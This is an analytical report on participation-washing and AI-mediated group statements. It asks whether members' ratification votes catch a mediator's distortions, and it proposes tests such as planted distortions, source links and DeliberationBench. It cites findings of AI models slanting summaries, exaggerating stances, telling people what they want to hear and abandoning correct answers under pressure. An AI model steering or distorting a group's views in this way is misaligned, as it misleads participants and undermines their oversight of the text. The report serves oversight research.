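Arnstein called consultation and placation tokenism because citizens can speak but can't ensure that anyone acts on what they say. Consultation can also mislead even when everyone answers sincerely. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods repeatedly found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds. According to Arnstein, most of them didn't know what else was possible and thought a small request had a better chance. If they had known that free health insurance was an option, they might not have ranked playgrounds so high. The mothers could have approved an accurate summary of their answers that still didn't show what they wanted most.

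Consultation can still improve a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents would have had no protection if the planners had been unwilling to listen.

Participants can be on one rung of the ladder for the wording of a group statement and on another for the policy. Members of a citizens' assembly may control every word of their recommendations, which puts them near the top for wording, but if the government remains free to ignore the whole document, they are at placation for policy. A convener who describes such an assembly as "citizens deciding" may be right about the text but overstate the members' power over policy.

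### The same complaint in development aid and AI

Aid agencies adopted participation widely in the late twentieth century, after critics objected that Western experts were planning other people's lives. *Participation* (Cooke and Kothari, 2001), a collection of essays by social scientists and development specialists, argues that it could lead to an unjust and illegitimate exercise of power. *Tyranny/Transformation* (Christens and Speer, 2006) summarises the book's three main charges. Agencies and funders used the language of participation while keeping control of decisions. Public meetings hid or reinforced inequalities within villages, because people with little power spoke up at their own risk. And participation became so popular that agencies stopped considering other methods.

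The book observes that outside facilitators commonly reinterpreted what local people said to fit what the project was due to deliver. A mediator drafting a group statement might similarly turn a complaint into a recommendation that suits the convener. The book also observes that local people learned what planners would fund and asked for that. Their approval could therefore be informed and deliberate without expressing what they would have chosen freely.

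A second collection of essays, from 2004, accepted much of this criticism but defended participation where the state responds to its citizens. Christens and Speer report that its contributors also recommended more modest claims about what participation achieves. For a group statement, that might mean writing "an AI system drafted this text from 200 people's comments, and 160 of them approved it" instead of "the people have spoken".

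Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) applied the warning about participation-washing to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling images for a training set, often without consent or pay; as consultation, in short projects; and as justice, in long-term partnerships of mutual benefit. A single vote on an AI-drafted statement would usually be consultation. They also note that when cities began to require participation workshops before approving building projects, the workshops could become performances in which experts ignored what people said. Requiring a vote on every AI-drafted statement could have the same result.

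*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) uses "participation-washing" for several failures: calling something participation when it isn't, doing participation badly, and using participants' voices to reach a goal set in advance. Only the last requires bad intentions, so a well-meaning convener can be guilty of the others. The paper's oldest example is British colonial rule in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from their involvement. The paper also argues that people have to know they are participating. By that standard, Habermolt users whose agents join a deliberation without their knowledge have not taken part in it, even though the platform counts their rankings.

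### Responsibility for a text that others shaped

These critics all worry about who answers for a decision afterwards. Arnstein wrote that participation without power lets officials "claim that all sides were considered". If participants sign the result rather than just attend, officials can also say that the participants chose it.

Arnstein describes officials who ask a neighbourhood council to sign a proposal for a centre with doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists in one building. Nobody tells the council members that the centre will only refer residents to existing agencies across town. They sign, and proudly tell their neighbours that they helped to create it. Once the centre opens, the agencies refuse to see anyone without a referral slip from it, so residents are worse off than before. Arnstein considered this kind of deception almost typical. The council members now share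 the blame for a centre whose purpose they had misunderstood, and their neighbours may complain to them first.

Participants can also become responsible for a plan they had objected to. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents discussed where to put six playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white. Several Black representatives pointed out that the white district would get four and theirs only two. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs. Most of the residents evidently did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers knew of fairer options, but the official record would show that the residents' own representatives had approved the unequal division.

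People who approve a text bear some responsibility for it. Adults who read a recommendation, have a real chance to refuse it and vote yes can be asked to defend that vote, and researchers reached a similar judgement about the members of the French climate convention. But responsibility should depend on what each party could have changed. If a mediator adds a condition about civic education to a statement on the voting age, and members can only accept or reject the whole text, they can fairly be asked why they accepted the statement, but the mediator's operator should have to explain the condition.

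Ratification tends to blur this division because the published vote names only the group as author. A reader who objects to the condition will probably write to the participants or criticise them in the press. A convener can prevent this by recording who wrote each part, which takes little work if the drafts still exist.

### What outside readers make of it

Participation-washing works only if participation impresses the audience, and several survey experiments suggest that it often does. *Mini-Public's Statements and Media as Transmitters of Deliberative Judgments* (Leino, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) reviews this research and reports that many people see citizens' assemblies and similar bodies as legitimate, that trust in them seems to depend particularly on their being made up of ordinary citizens, and that they can make policymaking look more legitimate to the wider public. Rejecting their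 recommendations may make policymaking look less legitimate.

Most of these experiments described a simplified or imaginary assembly to survey respondents, who had little reason to ask who had written its recommendations. They are better evidence about the reputation of citizens' assemblies than about the effect of having members vote on the text. An experiment on ratification would keep the recommendations the same and vary only whether readers learned that members had approved them.

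Leino and colleagues tested a real statement on people it might affect. In November 2022, a jury of 33 randomly selected residents of Lapland, in northern Finland, spent two weekends discussing forests and climate change and made ten recommendations, including an annual limit on logging. The following spring, the researchers randomly assigned other residents to read the jury's statement, a news story about it from the public broadcaster Yle, or neither. They analysed answers from 851 people.

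| Measure | Jury's statement | News story | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 43% | 38% | 38% |
| Satisfaction with forest policy (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Agreement that decisions on forests are fair (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

People who read the statement learned something, but it did not reliably change their view of forest policy or its legitimacy. Reading the news story did not increase people's knowledge overall, made more of them confident of a false claim about young forests, and lowered their opinion of current policy. The story covered three of the proposals and left out the jury's account of the facts and the main problems.

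The questions were about forest policy, which the jury had criticised, so the lower ratings may mean that readers of the news story believed the criticism, not that they distrusted the jury. Readers may also have been influenced by a passage saying that forestry professionals had made similar complaints. As Leino and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the effect of the source from that of the content. But it does show that an outside audience may never see the text that members approved, so jurors could check every word of their statement and still have no say over the version that most people read.

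AI involvement may reduce the legitimacy that participation brings. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each respondent read about six tasks in organising a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three assigned at random to AI and three to humans. When AI did the task, people's willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower and their rating of the deliberation's quality was 0.29 points lower. These effects are clear but not large, at roughly 15 and 22 per cent of a standard deviation.

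Respondents were particularly wary of AI for summarising content, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions, which are the tasks of an AI mediator. They rated it about the same as humans for fact-checking. People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI showed little or no such wariness. The survey described hypothetical tasks, and people who had used an AI mediator might feel differently, as the favourable ratings of the Habermas Machine suggest. But most people decide whether to join a deliberation before they have tried one.

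If sceptics stay away, the effect on ratification could be worse than the averages suggest. The people most likely to read an AI draft suspiciously would be missing from the vote, so the draft would get more approval and less scrutiny. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not test this, nor did they test whether promising participants a vote on the final text would bring sceptics back. If it did, conveners would have a strong incentive to offer a vote but much less incentive to make it demanding.

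### Having a say without having influence

One of the best-known findings of procedural-justice research, which studies how people judge the fairness of a procedure apart from its result, is that people accept decisions more readily when they have had a say, even if their say could not affect the decision. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley demonstrated this in a 1990 experiment in which 179 students were given a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and some not at all. Students who spoke afterwards still judged the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, and those who spoke beforehand judged it fairest. A feeling of control explained only part of the benefit.

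Listening to people treats them with respect, and they may reasonably value that even when they lose. But this result also suggests that a vote on a text nobody intends to change could make participants feel fairly treated. Their satisfaction with a ratification procedure is therefore poor evidence that they had influence. Similarly, AI facilitation left some people feeling more included although members did not contribute more equally. The students' task was brief and unimportant, so the benefit may be weaker among people who have given up several weekends and care about the outcome.

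In experiments published in 1979, Robert Folger and colleagues found that the benefit of having a say could disappear or reverse when people learned that a peer also considered the result unfair. Members of an assembly can easily learn this by talking to each other, but participants who deal only with an AI mediator can't, so they may stay content with a result that would anger them if they knew what the others thought.

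In Arnstein's account of New Haven, Connecticut, a large group saw through a procedure together. About 300 mostly hostile residents came to a meeting on the city's Model Cities proposal and asked why nobody had involved them in writing it. The official in charge told them the meeting itself was participation in planning. To prove it, he called for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to "asking who favors motherhood".

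The residents had seen similar exercises before, and they responded by demanding control of the programme. They eventually won a majority on its board, and their neighbourhood corporation received $110,000 of the $117,000 planning grant. About 15 of the first 75 cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of them angry residents had demanded it. These residents were organised and lived near one another. Strangers who approve a statement online and never meet again would find it much harder to turn disappointment into pressure.

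### Objections to mediators that seek approval

Some theorists object to AI mediation even when participants approve sincerely. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reach their own conclusions through argument. The Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, but on Volpe's reading he does not treat consensus as the goal of deliberation. Some agreement, for example on what counts as a reason, has to exist before people can argue. By this standard, a group still divided over the voting age after an honest argument has not failed, though that outcome would count as a failure for a mediator trained for endorsement.

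Palomo Hernández objects that a mediator's optimisation target contains a theory of democracy. He and Oleart also argue that treating disagreement as a technical problem depoliticises it, because an optimised text replaces people organising and contesting a decision. This approach also removes intermediaries such as parties, unions and campaign groups, which can keep pressing a demand after a deliberation ends. Individuals who each send comments to a machine do not form such a group. In New Haven, an existing parents' association challenged the officials.

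In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra doubts that isolated people who exchange text with a machine are deliberating. He points out that the Habermas Machine experiments measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect or understand one another, so the machine may have found wording that left the underlying conflict unresolved. Like Cohen and Kugelberg, he worries that people who see AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

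The machine's designers have answers to several of these points. Groups can reject its statements, and critiques gave minority views more weight. Participants' opinions converged only with a mediator, so the procedure did more than find clever wording. Private exchanges with a machine also protect people whom confident speakers would silence in a meeting, a benefit that Sætra, who prefers face-to-face friction, tends to underrate.

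These answers work best against the charge that the machine suppresses minorities. They work less well against Volpe, who objects to the aim rather than to how well the machine achieves it. High endorsement can't show that endorsement was the right thing to seek. But many groups have to produce a common text, and someone then has to look for wording that most members can accept. Volpe's argument is strongest where a convener could have published a map of the disagreement but chose a consensus statement because it looked better.

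### The case for a veto that nobody uses

Defenders of sign-off can reply that a veto can improve a text without ever being used, because a drafter who expects a vote has to consider what participants will accept. On this view, a successful check would produce a long record of approval.

The value of such a veto depends on the reversion point. In the five-member example, where the drafter wants a text at 9, a majority vote limits the text to 6 if rejection means returning to 4, but allows 9 if rejection means returning to 1. The minutes record a successful vote in both cases, so an outsider could not tell the two cases apart.

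A drafter who is unsure what people will accept should be more cautious still. Suppose the current policy is at 2, and the drafter knows only that the strongest acceptable text lies somewhere between 6 and 10, with every point equally likely. A text at position y, within that range, then passes with probability (10 − y)/4, and the drafter's expected gain over current policy is

(y − 2)(10 − y)/4.

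This comes to 3 for a text at 8, 3.75 at 7 and 4 at 6, so the drafter does best at 6. If the drafter knew that the true limit was 8, it would propose 8. Uncertainty therefore moves the text 2 points towards the median member. A mediator that predicts endorsement accurately removes this uncertainty, and with it much of the restraint. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the drafter gets only one attempt. Oregon's school boards, which could put the same budget to voters again, had less reason for caution.)

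In Arnstein's Philadelphia case, officials gave way to people whose endorsement they wanted. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders protested, and the city gave them a couple of weeks to review it after one threatened to organise the neighbourhood against it. Residents then replaced the section on citizen participation, and the city submitted their version word for word. The residents' organisation received five of the 11 seats on the policy committee, and the city's programme staff had to settle any differences with the residents before sending plans to the city council.

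The endorsement gave residents leverage, but so did the threat of a public protest that might have cost the city its grant. Participants in an online consultation can refuse to approve a text but can rarely threaten anything more. The city also hadn't anticipated the objection when it wrote the application, so the case shows the effect of a threatened veto and is weaker evidence that drafters restrain themselves in advance.

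Public approval also puts members in a position to object if their statement is later misreported. If members have approved "the government should lower the voting age" and a ministry reports that they asked it to "consider" doing so, any member can point to the adopted text. An outside critic could notice the same change, but a member can add "that is not what we voted for". The French climate convention's approved report likewise gave everyone a fixed text to compare with the government's weaker measures. Since a government may lose legitimacy by rejecting an assembly's recommendations, a convener who advertises the members' approval makes it riskier to ignore those recommendations later.

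This protection covers changes made after the vote. A member who later discovers that the mediator softened the text before the vote is in a weaker position, because the convener can reply that the member approved it. Sign-off therefore protects an adopted text from the authorities better than it protects participants from the drafter.

### Signs of a real check

A group statement can win 95 per cent approval because the prospect of a vote deterred the drafter from steering it, or because the vote was only a formality. To tell which, an outsider has to look at how the vote came about.

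| What to look at | Points to a real check | Points to a ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a no | Announced before drafting, and tolerable for participants | Unclear, or the loss of all their work |
| Time | Enough to compare the text with their own comments | The text arrives at the meeting that approves it |
| Advice | Participants choose someone to explain technical wording | The drafter explains its own text |
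| The question | Disputed wording, with alternatives | Aims that almost nobody opposes |
| Drafting record | Published drafts show changes of substance after objections | Only the final text is public |
| After the vote | Participants see later edits and can dispute them | Staff summarise the text without asking them |

The row on advice comes from Arnstein's repeated point that participants need advisers of their own. The people who signed off on the neighbourhood centre had no technical adviser of their own to explain the fine print. In Philadelphia, residents received more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and organisers. An AI equivalent might be a second model that participants control and can ask what a clause leaves out, though it could have some of the same blind spots as the drafter.

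Software could supply much of the drafting record. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes linking every clause to the comments that seem to support it, so that participants can ask what their comments influenced or why a clause is there. Similar wording doesn't prove that a comment had any effect, so the system would also regenerate the clause without the comment to see whether it changes. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them up to three times per round, or more if they are from under-represented groups. They would also have a veto over the final text. The design is still a blueprint, and nobody has yet shown that participants would use these tools or that the links would be accurate enough to rely on.

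Conveners can imitate most of these signs once they know outsiders look for them. A drafter can plant an extreme phrase in the first version and remove it after the predictable objections, which produces an impressive record of changes. Signs that require the convener to give up some control are harder to fake. A convener that lets participants choose their own adviser, publishes every draft and commits in advance to publishing a rejection can't be sure of getting the text it wants.

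## How to test whether ratification catches steering

A convener can't tell from the final vote how many distortions participants would have caught, even after publishing every draft. That number depends on how often individual members notice a distortion and how many of them have to object before their objections have any effect.

### From one reader to a group vote

If each of n members independently notices a distortion with probability p, the chance that at least one of them notices is

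1 − (1 − p)^n.

For five members and p = 0.22, this is about 71 per cent. The 0.22 is the rate at which Swedish voters corrected altered survey answers. It is only illustrative, because nobody has measured p for group statements.

In an assembly of 100 with an 80 per cent threshold, at least 21 members have to vote against a text to stop it. The last column of the table gives the chance that this happens if everyone who notices the distortion votes no and everyone else votes yes.

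| Chance that each member notices | At least one of 5 notices | At least one of 100 notices | At least 21 of 100 notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 71% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 15% | 56% | Over 99.9% | 7% |
| 10% | 41% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, about ten assembly members would notice the distortion, but the text would still pass almost every time. A large group therefore catches far more distortions if one member's objection can start a check than if the group relies on the vote count.

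Members who notice may still vote yes, for instance because they dislike the alternative. If half of them do, the 63 per cent chance of rejection in the top row falls to well under 1 per cent. Existing opposition raises the chance of rejection. If ten members would reject any version of the text, only 11 of the other 90 have to notice, and at p = 0.10 the chance of rejection rises to about 29 per cent. But many of the votes against the text would then come from people who had not noticed anything.

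The model also assumes that members notice distortions independently, which is wrong if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half of all distortions are easy to see, so that each member has a 40 per cent chance of noticing them, and the other half are subtle, with a 4 per cent chance. The average is still 22 per cent, but the chance that at least one of five members notices a distortion drops from 71 to 55 per cent. The assembly of 100 would reject nearly all the easy distortions and none of the subtle ones, so it would catch half. Increasing the assembly to 1,000 would raise the chance of rejection from 63 to 93 per cent if members noticed independently, but it would stay at 50 per cent if they tended to miss the same ones.

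Differences in alertness between people matter less. In Wu's experiment with swapped AI responses, 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps. About 34 would have done so if everyone had been equally likely to object, so some people were apparently more alert than others. If a convener draws members at random, these differences don't change the chance that a group catches a single distortion, since each member's chance is still p on average. They matter more when the same five people check one draft after another, because a group with no alert member will keep missing distortions.

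### Inserting known distortions

Researchers could measure p by distorting some drafts and comparing how people react to those with how they react to faithful ones. Suppose a group of five is split four to one, and a faithful draft reads, "Most of us think the voting age should be 16. One of us objects that schools teach too little about politics." The researchers could prepare three altered versions of this draft.

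| Distortion | What the altered draft does |
|---|---|
| Changed emphasis | Replaces "should be 16" with "could be 16" |
| Dropped objection | Leaves out the second sentence |
| Added claim | Adds "We also think voting should be compulsory" |

Other readers should first compare the drafts with the original opinions to confirm that only the altered ones misrepresent them. Otherwise, a low detection rate might only mean that there was little to detect. Jakesch and colleagues made a similar check on their slanted writing assistant. Raters judged that 86 per cent of its full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side, but only 62 per cent of those that completed a sentence the participant had begun.

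The distortions should also vary in size. The facilitators in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* moved a charity's share of the budget by at most 5.5 percentage points in the clearest case. A test that used only complete reversals would probably overstate how well participants catch steering.

Participants would vote and write critiques as usual, before anyone mentioned distortion. The researchers could then ask an open question about their impressions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) used this method to count the participants who mentioned, unprompted, that an AI adviser seemed to have an ulterior motive, and compared the counts between types of adviser. Next, participants would mark any sentence that misreported the group and say whether anything was missing. Finally, the researchers would reveal the changes and ask who had noticed them.

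These steps are needed because participants can notice a swap without objecting to it. Participants objected to only 9 per cent of Wu's swaps, but 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of them. Nine people who had objected to nothing described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Counting only votes would miss people like them, while relying only on the debriefing would include people who realised what had happened only once someone asked.

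Faithful drafts show how often people object to accurate text. If a share h of readers mark the altered sentence and a share f mark the same sentence in its faithful form, an estimate of the share who noticed is

(h − f) / (1 − f).

With h = 0.30 and f = 0.10, the formula gives 22 per cent. It assumes that people who miss the distortion mark the sentence as often as readers of the faithful draft do.

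If a distortion lowered approval from 90 to 85 per cent, such a study would need about 680 independent readers of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Researchers could give members of the same group different versions, but those members couldn't then discuss a common draft. A second stage, with one version per group, would show whether members who object persuade others during discussion or drop their objections.

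Planting errors in a real assembly would be harder to justify. The convener would at least have to correct the text before publication, and members who knew errors might appear would read more carefully than usual.

### The nearest existing tests

No published study appears to have run this full test on group statements. Bakker and colleagues' test with omitted opinions came closest, but it measured only ratings.

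Doctors have faced a similar test with AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which suggests a detection rate of 25 to 35 per cent. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, so in other cases they must have edited the draft but left the error in. All but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics, yet 75 per cent considered the drafts safe.

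Even readers asked to find errors miss most of them. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic peer review, describes a test in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, examined each paper, and on average a reviewer found no more than about three of its nine errors.

These results make it unwise to assume that participants will catch most distortions, but they can't provide a value for p because the doctors and reviewers were looking for mistakes about medicine and research methods rather than misreports of their own views.

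### Source links and lists of omissions

If each sentence in the group statement linked to its source comments, a member who doubted that the group wanted compulsory voting could check whether anyone had asked for it.

They would also make it practical to act on a single objection. Suppose 3 per cent of members wrongly object to a faithful draft, which is about the rate of false alarms in the photograph experiment by Grassi and colleagues. In an assembly of 100, 95 per cent of faithful drafts would then draw at least one objection, so a rule that let one objection block the text would block nearly all of them. If each objection only triggered a comparison with the sources, the assembly would have to make about three comparisons per faithful draft.

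*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* estimates that computing for its untested system, which includes such links, would cost about $8 for 500 participants and $800 for 50,000. Human review would be the larger burden, taking 30 minutes for the smaller group and more than 24 hours for the larger one. The paper also lists ways the system could fail: people could write comments designed to attract credit, organisers could display links selectively, and participants might be less candid on sensitive subjects if others could trace their words back to them.

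Links to comments can't reveal a slant that comes from the mediator's instructions. Detecting that slant requires an audit of the prompt, like the one Tsirtsis and colleagues ran on Grok. Participants can't run this audit themselves, so the convener would have to give an independent auditor access.

Links also start from the text, so they don't lead to a comment that the text ignores. A list of omissions works in the other direction. The same proposal scores the omission of important critiques as the sum, over each critique x, of

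s(x) · (1 − m(x)),

where s(x) is the critique's importance and m(x) is its similarity in meaning to the closest clause in the draft. In the paper's invented example, 12 of 200 participants want better disabled access to transport. The closest clause mentions only "inclusive design" and has a similarity of 0.52, below the suggested cut-off of 0.7, so the system would flag the subject as under-represented. The measure would be much less useful for a change from "should" to "could", since the two sentences would probably have very similar embeddings.

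Such lists can probably help, judging by the missed ideas in the MIT assembly's transcripts and the research on AI-written critiques that Tessler and colleagues cite. But a model that omits minority views from a summary may also omit them from its list of what the summary left out.

Specialised checkers may do better and are much faster. The trained judge in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* took about 0.03 seconds per opinion, while most general-purpose models took more than eight. Checking one summary against 1,000 opinions would therefore take about half a minute instead of more than two hours.

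A checker also needs to see the original comments. When Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen a response they had rejected, nine almost always objected. But one model accepted the false claim 51.7 per cent of the time when its earlier reasoning was missing from the conversation, up from 1.5 per cent. Most models also gave up a correct choice under explicit pressure, so an organiser should not tell the checker that the group has already approved the draft.

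The main drawback of an omission list is the time members spend reading it. If it is too long, they will skim it, and if the organiser shortens it, the organiser decides which omissions they see. A short list could also make them less careful, because they might take it as proof that nothing else was missing.

### Writing first, competing drafts and assigned objectors

In a blank-page stage, participants write down their views before they see any draft, so they can later compare the draft with what they wrote. This also records their views before an AI assistant can change them.

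The AI also has less to invent when it is given more of a participant's own writing. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, distortion averaged 10.5 points on 0-to-100 scales when the model was given only an agreement rating, and about 5 to 6 points when it was given the writer's full paragraph.

But writing first does not ensure that people check the result, since those participants had all written their own paragraph and still seldom edited the AI's. An organiser would probably have to show the two texts side by side and ask about specific differences. The stage also takes time and favours people who write easily. And if the organiser treats first opinions as the standard, a participant who changes their mind for good reasons will appear to have been steered.

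Competing drafts can reveal choices that members would miss in a single text, as the Irish ballot on abortion did by listing reasons with and without the word "serious". For group statements, two drafters could work separately from the same comments, and members could ask about any point on which the drafts differed. This doubles the reading and requires a rule for combining the texts, but it need not involve an elaborate exchange between AI systems. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a benchmark in which picking the best of several outputs did six times better than the best procedure for having models deliberate together.

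Drafts from two language models may not be independent. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT distorted readers' impressions of writers in the same direction on 18 of the 20 scales that Röttger and colleagues tested, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions. A draft by a member of the group would be a better comparison, though it would reflect that member's slant.

People may also choose the less faithful draft, since writers in the same research liked AI paragraphs more when the paragraphs exaggerated their stance more. Competing drafts are therefore more useful for finding differences to discuss than for choosing a winner by vote.

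The organiser could instead assign a few members to look for faults. Objecting would then be their duty, which should make it easier for people who notice problems but prefer not to cause trouble to speak up. If each of three reviewers had a 30 per cent chance of finding a distortion, at least one would find it 66 per cent of the time, provided they didn't tend to miss the same things.

Training may not improve those odds. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied widely. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* mentions weak evidence that an additional review based on reporting guidelines brings small improvements. The equivalent for a group statement might be a checklist for confirming that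 each claim has a source and each objection still appears.

Groups can also easily ignore an assigned objector. In the 96-person experiment with AI-written counterarguments, final decisions matched the senior members' preferences in 80 per cent of cases across all conditions (*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 2026). Objectors would have more effect if the rules required a written answer to each objection or a separate vote on the disputed sentence.

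Deliberately inserting distortions into draft statements could test all these procedures against each other. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes an experiment with 750 people in five conditions, some without source links or the right to challenge a clause, costing $11,000 to $15,000. It would measure endorsement, perceived legitimacy and the survival of minority views. Adding planted distortions would show whether the links help people catch errors or only make them trust the text more. The study might have to be larger than planned, because 150 people per condition make only 30 groups of five.

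### DeliberationBench and its limits

Planted distortions test whether people catch changes to a text. They can't show whether a mediator changed people's opinions before the vote, or whether such a change was steering or the result of good arguments. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging AI influence by comparing it with deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If conversations with an AI move opinions in the same direction as this process, Hewitt and colleagues see that as a first reason to consider the influence desirable.

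They asked 4,088 people in the US for their views on 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbots. They then assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss their topic with one of six language models, and the rest to talk to a model about travel. Among those who discussed the topic, average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, both on US political questions (p = 0.02) and on questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it.

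Deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, which is another reason to doubt that comparing drafts from different models would reveal their slant.

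Agreement with the polls across many questions does not rule out steering on one of them. A correlation changes little if a model pushes people the wrong way on one proposal out of 65, and not at all if it moves people twice as far as the polls did on every proposal. A convener with one question to settle would need to examine that question separately.

Deliberative polls are also an imperfect standard. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the briefing materials, that the polls reflect Western liberal ideas of good influence, and that their data come only from the US. Polls also become outdated, and an AI could sometimes move people away from a poll's result by giving them better information. They therefore advise investigating each large difference and warn developers against training models to match the polls.

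Most group statements have no earlier poll on the same question. A convener could run a human-led deliberation alongside the AI-mediated one, with similar participants and the same evidence, and compare how opinions changed. This would cost much more than testing a draft, and it still would not detect steering that came from the shared question or evidence.
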